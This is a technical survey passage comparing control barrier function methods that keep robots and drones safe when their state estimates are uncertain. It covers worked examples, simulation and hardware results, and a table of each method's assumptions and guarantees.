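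In a flight test, a small Crazyflie drone had to follow a figure-of-eight path that crossed a physical barrier. With the ordinary safety filter, the drone slowed but still crashed into the barrier, while the new filter kept it clear. The flight used an extended Kalman filter, and Agrawal and Panagou assumed that the true state lay within its 99.8% confidence region. That assumption can fail, so the flight did not have the theorem's full guarantee. The disturbance bound is also fixed, so it can cover brakes whose error grows with the command only if the command is limited.

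### When a margin hides a safe input

The objection about missing inputs has a small example in Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*. The state is a single number that follows

$$\dot x = x(x^2 - 1.1025) + (1 - x^2)\,u ,$$

and $h = 1 - x^2$ with $\alpha(r) = r$. The estimate is 1, and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The input $u = 2$ satisfies the barrier inequality at all these states, with at least 0.088 to spare.

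The MR-CBF condition nevertheless has no solution. The input has no effect on $h$ at the estimate, and without input the barrier inequality holds by only 0.205, less than the Lipschitz margin of about 0.34. The 2024 definition of an ROCBF uses a single Lipschitz constant, which gives a margin of only 0.125 at $u = 2$, so this input satisfies the condition. But the upper bound that Lindemann and colleagues suggest for learning fails in the same way as the MR-CBF condition.

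Tan and colleagues avoid Lipschitz constants. At any one state the barrier inequality is $\sigma_0(x) + \langle q(x), u\rangle \ge 0$, where $q = G^\top\nabla h$ is again the effect of the input on the margin and $\sigma_0$ collects the other terms. This inequality depends on the state only through the pair $(q, \sigma_0)$. The filter can replace the set of pairs for all possible states with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. This rules out no safe input, because every point of the hull is a weighted average of pairs, and an input that satisfies several linear inequalities also satisfies their weighted average.

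If the hull has flat faces, a dual formulation turns the infinitely many constraints into one quadratic program. Otherwise the filter encloses the hull in a slightly larger shape. In a simulation with two state variables, the MR-CBF had no solution once the error in each variable could exceed 0.1. Tan and colleagues ran the duality filter from ten starting points, and it kept $h$ non-negative at every error size they tested.

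*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) also works with the whole set of possible states. Its filter uses network-verification tools to bound a neural network's estimate, even when an attacker has altered the image. It then applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a controller can still avoid danger.

### A margin that needs no error bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada proposed a simpler change to the filter in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*. Their robust CBF (R-CBF) adds a term that depends only on the effect of the input, $\|q\|$, which many papers write as $\|L_g h\|$. The condition is

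$$\langle \nabla h, F + Gu\rangle + \alpha(h) \ \ge\ \rho(\|q\|), \qquad \text{for example}\quad \rho(\|q\|) = \gamma_1\|q\| + \gamma_2\|q\|^2 ,$$

with positive constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The filter evaluates it at the estimate and never uses the size of the estimation error.

In general, $\rho$ must be zero at zero, grow at least in proportion to $\|q\|$, and either eventually outgrow every linear function or at least never fall arbitrarily far below a linear function. The quadratic term alone would give the input-to-state safe filter, which usually protects only an enlarged set. The linear term alone protects $C$ against small errors but gives no guarantee for errors above a threshold.

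With a control law $k$, a wrong estimate means that the machine receives the input $k(\hat x)$ instead of $k(x)$. Let $\bar d$ be the largest possible difference between the two. Then

$$\dot h + \alpha(h) \ \ge\ \gamma_2\|q\|^2 - (\bar d - \gamma_1)\|q\| .$$

If $\bar d \le \gamma_1$, the right-hand side is never negative, and $C$ stays invariant. For larger errors, completing the square shows that it is at least $-(\bar d - \gamma_1)^2/(4\gamma_2)$. With $\alpha(r) = r$, the machine then stays in the enlarged set

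$$\left\{x : h(x) \ge -\frac{(\bar d - \gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2}\right\} .$$

If $k$ has Lipschitz constant $L_k$ and the estimate is wrong by at most $\delta$, then $\bar d$ is at most $L_k\delta$. The set $C$ is therefore safe for errors up to $\gamma_1/L_k$. If $k$ has no global Lipschitz constant, the paper proves similar results on a bounded region around $C$, with an upper limit on the error. In both cases the set is also asymptotically stable, so a machine that starts somewhat outside it moves back.

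For a numerical example, take the robot near the wall with exact velocity control, $h = x - 1$ and $\alpha(r) = r$. Let $\gamma_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.05$. If the ordinary controller always drives towards the wall, the filter applies $u = 1.15 - \hat x$, so $L_k = 1$. Errors of up to 0.1 m leave $C$ invariant. If the estimate may be wrong by 0.2 m, the formula gives

$$h \ \ge\ -\frac{(0.2 - 0.1)^2}{4 \times 0.05} = -0.05 ,$$

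so the robot stays at least 0.95 m from the wall. That is exactly where it comes to rest when the estimate is 0.2 m too large. A designer who knows about the 0.2 m error could set $\gamma_1 = 0.2$ and keep $C$ itself invariant.

Without input limits, every CBF is also an R-CBF. Where the input has no effect on $h$, the new term is zero and the R-CBF condition is the same as the ordinary CBF condition. Everywhere else, a large enough input satisfies the R-CBF condition. This argument relies on the strict inequality in the paper's definition of a CBF, and it fails for real actuators because their inputs are limited. For the car with $h = p - v^2/10$, the new term requires extra braking of $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 v/5$. On the boundary of $C$ the car already needs full braking, so the condition has no solution there.

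Larger constants do not always help, because they can make the control law steeper. A small estimation error then changes the input more, and the tolerable error shrinks. The paper suggests starting with small values and raising them gradually.

In a simulation, a wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of the centre of a corridor while following a path that swung out to 2 m. The errors in its estimates always made it seem safer than it was. With an error level of 0.1, both the ordinary filter and the input-to-state safe filter let it leave the corridor. R-CBFs kept it inside up to an error threshold that depended on the constants. With $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 2$, however, the robot stayed near the centre and barely followed its path. A simulated Segway with an error level of 0.2 stayed in its safe set with an R-CBF but not with an ordinary CBF.

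If inputs are unlimited and $h$ is an MR-CBF for some constant error bound, $h$ is also an R-CBF, but the converse is false. The paper also compares the two in a simulation of the scalar system from Tan's example, starting at $x = 1.3$, outside the safe set. Beyond a certain error level, the state grew without limit under the MR-CBF controller, while the R-CBF controller kept it bounded. This shows that R-CBFs fail less severely, but it does not contradict the MR-CBF theorem, which does not cover starts outside the safe set.

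When a reliable error bound is available, though, the MR-CBF guarantees $C$ itself wherever its condition has a solution. An R-CBF guarantees $C$ only if its constants are large enough, and Tan and colleagues point out that nobody has a systematic way to choose them for a known set of errors.

### Adjusting the margin while the robot drives

Fixed constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ make the robot equally cautious everywhere, so *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) chooses new values at every control step. Its program picks 100 states within the current error bound of the estimate. For each candidate pair, it computes the filter's input at all of these states and uses the largest difference from the input at the estimate in place of $\bar d$. It then chooses the pair that enlarges the invariant set least.

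Unlike the original R-CBF, the method therefore needs an error bound to build its controller. Its theorem also assumes that the sets $\{h \ge -\beta\}$ are bounded and that the gradient of $h$ is nonzero on the boundary of $C$ and outside it. The guarantee has the same form as before. If the error is at most $\gamma_1/L_k$, $C$ is safe, and otherwise a larger set is safe. In practice the guarantee is approximate, because 100 samples can miss the state with the largest difference.

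Using a separate pair of constants for each obstacle would slow the search, so Daş and colleagues combine all obstacles and edges into one function. They do this by solving Poisson's equation, which yields a smooth function that is zero on the boundary of the free space and positive inside it. They also subtract a term that grows as the robot turns away from a safe heading. Without this term, steering has no immediate effect on $h$, and the filter can only slow the robot down.

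They tested the filter on a tracked robot on a raised platform with two obstacles. The robot estimated its position with a camera and an inertial sensor, and the error bound was the estimator's 95% confidence region. In simulation, with position errors of up to 5 cm along the course and 10 cm across it, three versions had all been safe: fixed constants, constants that depended only on $h$, and the new method. On the real robot, the results differed:

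| Filter | Result on the platform | Time away from the reference path |
|---|---|---|
| Constants chosen at every step | safe | 16.6 s |
| Constants that depend on $h$ | violated the safety constraint | 26.3 s |
| Fixed constants | safe, but braked early | 35.8 s |
| Ordinary CBF without the heading term | stuck at the first obstacle | 34.2 s |
| Heading term, but no margin | fell off the platform after 24 s | 26.0 s |

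The constants that depended on $h$ failed because they could not be adjusted when the estimation error grew. The new method took about 13 ms per step, within the 20 ms available. The test covers only one course, so it gives little evidence of how often the filter would fail elsewhere.

### Learning the margin from simulated runs

Rober and colleagues train a neural network to supply the margin. They start from their drift-measurement-robust CBF (DMR-CBF), whose margin covers the worst case only for the terms without the control input. The network first learns to reproduce this margin from the estimate and its error bound, which replaces an optimization at every step with one quick calculation.

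The resulting neural measurement-robust CBF (NMR-CBF) is initially as conservative as its teacher. Further training uses whole simulated runs in which the estimate has a constant offset. This training penalizes the network when the true state comes too close to an obstacle, when the filter changes the proposed input, and when the margin is large. The network can therefore reduce the margin wherever the runs stay safe with a smaller one.

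The NMR-CBF lacks the safety check that the DMR-CBF performs after each step. Nothing prevents its network from predicting too small a margin, especially in situations unlike its training data.

Rober and colleagues compared the filters in a planar simulation with a point mass and an obstacle of 0.25 m radius. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of six error levels, with position errors of up to 0.5 m at the highest. The step-by-step R-CBF of Daş and colleagues had no collisions at levels up to 0.2 m, but had increasingly many from 0.3 m upward. This fits the results from the tracked robot's simulation, where the errors were no more than 10 cm. The duality filter often took very long because it could not settle on a side of the obstacle. *GUARDIAN* requires a single input and the point mass has two, so its assumptions did not hold and some runs ended in collisions. The DMR-CBF and the NMR-CBF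 had no collisions at any level.

They repeated the test with a drone that had 12 state variables and additional limits on its tilt and altitude. These are the results at an error level of 0.3:

| Filter | Safety violations | Ran out of time | Time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, both constants 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
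| R-CBF, both constants 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| R-CBF with adjusted constants | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Duality filter | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

In this test, the system reached the goal almost as quickly with the duality filter as with the new filters, so the duality filter's main drawback was computing time. No violations in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%.

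Rober and colleagues added a 15 cm sideways error to the natural drift of the four-legged robot's position estimate, then sent it past two obstacles ten times with each filter. The robot collided in three runs with the ordinary CBF and in none with the NMR-CBF. If both filters were equally safe, there would still be about an 11% chance that all three collisions happened with the ordinary CBF. The recorded paths are stronger evidence than the count because they link the collisions to the estimation error.

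### Keeping the state where a safe input exists

A filter that searches the whole set of possible states finds a safe input whenever there is one, but sometimes there is none. For example, suppose the system $\dot x = x + u$ must stay between −1 and 1, with $h = 1 - x^2$ and $\alpha(r) = r$, and the state estimate is zero with an error of up to 0.6. The barrier inequality requires a negative $u$ at $x = 0.6$ and a positive $u$ at $x = -0.6$, so no input satisfies it at both states. With an estimate of zero, one input can satisfy the inequality at every possible state only if the error is at most $1/\sqrt3$, about 0.58.

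Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, prevent the machine from reaching such situations. They consider machines with a single input, so $q$ is a number. If $q$ never changes sign in $C$, a strong enough input in the right direction is safe for every possible state, however large the error. If $q$ does change sign, they add a second barrier function,

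$$h_2 = q - \varepsilon ,$$

with a small positive $\varepsilon$. Keeping $h_2$ non-negative keeps $q$ positive, and with it the existence of a safe input for $h$.

The second barrier also needs a safe input, so its input effect, $q_2 = \langle \nabla q, G\rangle$, must keep its sign too. If it doesn't, the construction adds a third barrier function, $h_3 = q_2 - \varepsilon$, and so on. The framework assumes that after some number $m$ of steps the effect $q_m$ keeps one sign and stays away from zero throughout $C$. For a polynomial $h$ and a constant $G$, repeated differentiation ends in a constant, and the assumption holds if this constant is not zero.

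All the barriers must also require a push in the same direction. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that this is possible when $m$ is odd, or when $m$ is even and $q_m$ is positive. For odd $m$ and negative $q_m$, they use a mirrored construction that keeps $q$ below $-\varepsilon$. Any remaining states then form a subset of $C$ that some controller can keep invariant, given any bounded set of possible states that contains the true one.

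The theorem doesn't cover systems where $m$ is even and $q_m$ is negative, such as the system with $h = 1 - x^2$, where $q = -2x$ and $q_2 = -2$. One barrier would have to push the state away from −1 and the other away from zero, in opposite directions. In general, the method suits machines that must stay outside a rounded obstacle better than those that must stay inside a corridor.

The main simulation used a system with two state variables and

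$$h = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2 - 1 ,$$

so the forbidden region is an ellipse around the origin. Here $q = 2x_2 - \tfrac12x_1$ and $q_2 = 2$. Each variable could be wrong by up to 0.5. Under the duality filter, trajectories from several starting points ran into a region where no safe input existed. With the second barrier and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the simulated trajectories avoided both this region and the ellipse. In another simulation, of a robot arm with errors of up to 0.1, the original $h$ was not even a valid CBF, but the method still found a subset that the controller could protect.

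With the extra barrier, the state can no longer cross the line where $q = 0$, so it must stay on the side of the ellipse where it started. A small $\varepsilon$ leaves more room but can require strong inputs. If the terms without the input can be as low as −1, the paper's formula for a safe input requires an input of at least $1/\varepsilon = 10$. The theory assumes that the actuator can deliver this.

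*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* uses a backup controller to guarantee safety when inputs are limited. The filter predicts the path that the estimate would follow under this controller and surrounds it with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. If the whole tube is safe and ends in a small backup set, the backup controller's input is safe and within the limits. The method requires exactly known dynamics and a backup controller that keeps the true state in the backup set despite the estimation error there.

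In the general formula, the radius of the tube after $\tau$ seconds is the current error bound times $e^{(L_F + L_G\bar u)\tau}$, where $L_F$ and $L_G$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and $\bar u$ is the largest backup input. If $L_F + L_G\bar u = 1$ per second, an error of 0.2 grows to about 1.5 after two seconds. Long predictions therefore require accurate estimates or tighter bounds.

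### Accepting a small risk

Normally distributed noise has no finite upper bound, so some filters limit the probability of a violation instead. Vahs, Pek and Tumova proposed belief CBFs for this purpose in 2023. These barrier functions depend on a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states, rather than on a single estimate. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) addresses sensors whose noise varies with the state.

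*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) represents the belief about obstacles with weighted particles, each a possible obstacle. Its condition requires enough particles to be at a safe distance. If the accepted risk is 5% and each particle has weight 0.01, up to five may be unsafe. The count of unsafe particles jumps as the machine moves, so the paper replaces the count with a smoother function that has a usable gradient.

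*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) calculates how normally distributed measurement errors affect $h$. It then subtracts a margin based on conditional value at risk, the average outcome across a chosen worst percentage of cases. For the worst 5%, this margin is about 2.1 standard deviations of $h$, so if the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the filter keeps about 1 m in reserve. The margin's reliability depends on how well the assumed distribution matches the actual errors.

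### Requirements and guarantees compared

| Method | What it must know | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CBF and ROCBF | Error bounds, Lipschitz constants and a measurement that fixes the state | $C$ stays invariant | The margins may leave no solution |
| Input-to-state stable observer (Agrawal and Panagou) | Disturbance bounds and how the estimation error shrinks | $C$ stays invariant | The start is too close to the boundary, or the input is too weak |
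| Bounded-error observer (Agrawal and Panagou) | A set that contains the state and the sign of each input's effect | $C$ stays invariant | The sign is uncertain, or the input is too weak |
| Duality filter (Tan and colleagues) | Exact dynamics and the set of possible states | $C$ stays invariant while a solution exists | The solution may vanish, and many state variables make it slow |
| R-CBF (*Safety Under State Uncertainty*) | The dynamics; an error bound only to compute the guarantee | $C$ for small errors, a larger set for larger ones | Input limits may leave no solution |
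| R-CBF adjusted at every step (Daş and colleagues) | A current error bound | As for the R-CBF, but sampling makes it approximate | Large errors |
| DMR-CBF (Rober and colleagues) | Exact dynamics and an error bound | $C$ stays invariant if every step passes the check | A step fails the check |
| NMR-CBF (Rober and colleagues) | An error bound and simulated training runs | None | Situations unlike the training data |
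| Recursive CBFs (Nanayakkara and colleagues) | Exact dynamics, the set of possible states and an effect $q_m$ of fixed sign | A subset of $C$ stays invariant and always has a safe input | Several inputs, input limits and many corridors |
| Backup CBF for estimated states (*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*) | Exact dynamics, an error bound and a robust backup controller | A safe input always exists within the limits | The tube becomes too wide |
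| Probabilistic CBFs | The distribution of the errors | A limit on the risk | The assumed distribution is wrong |
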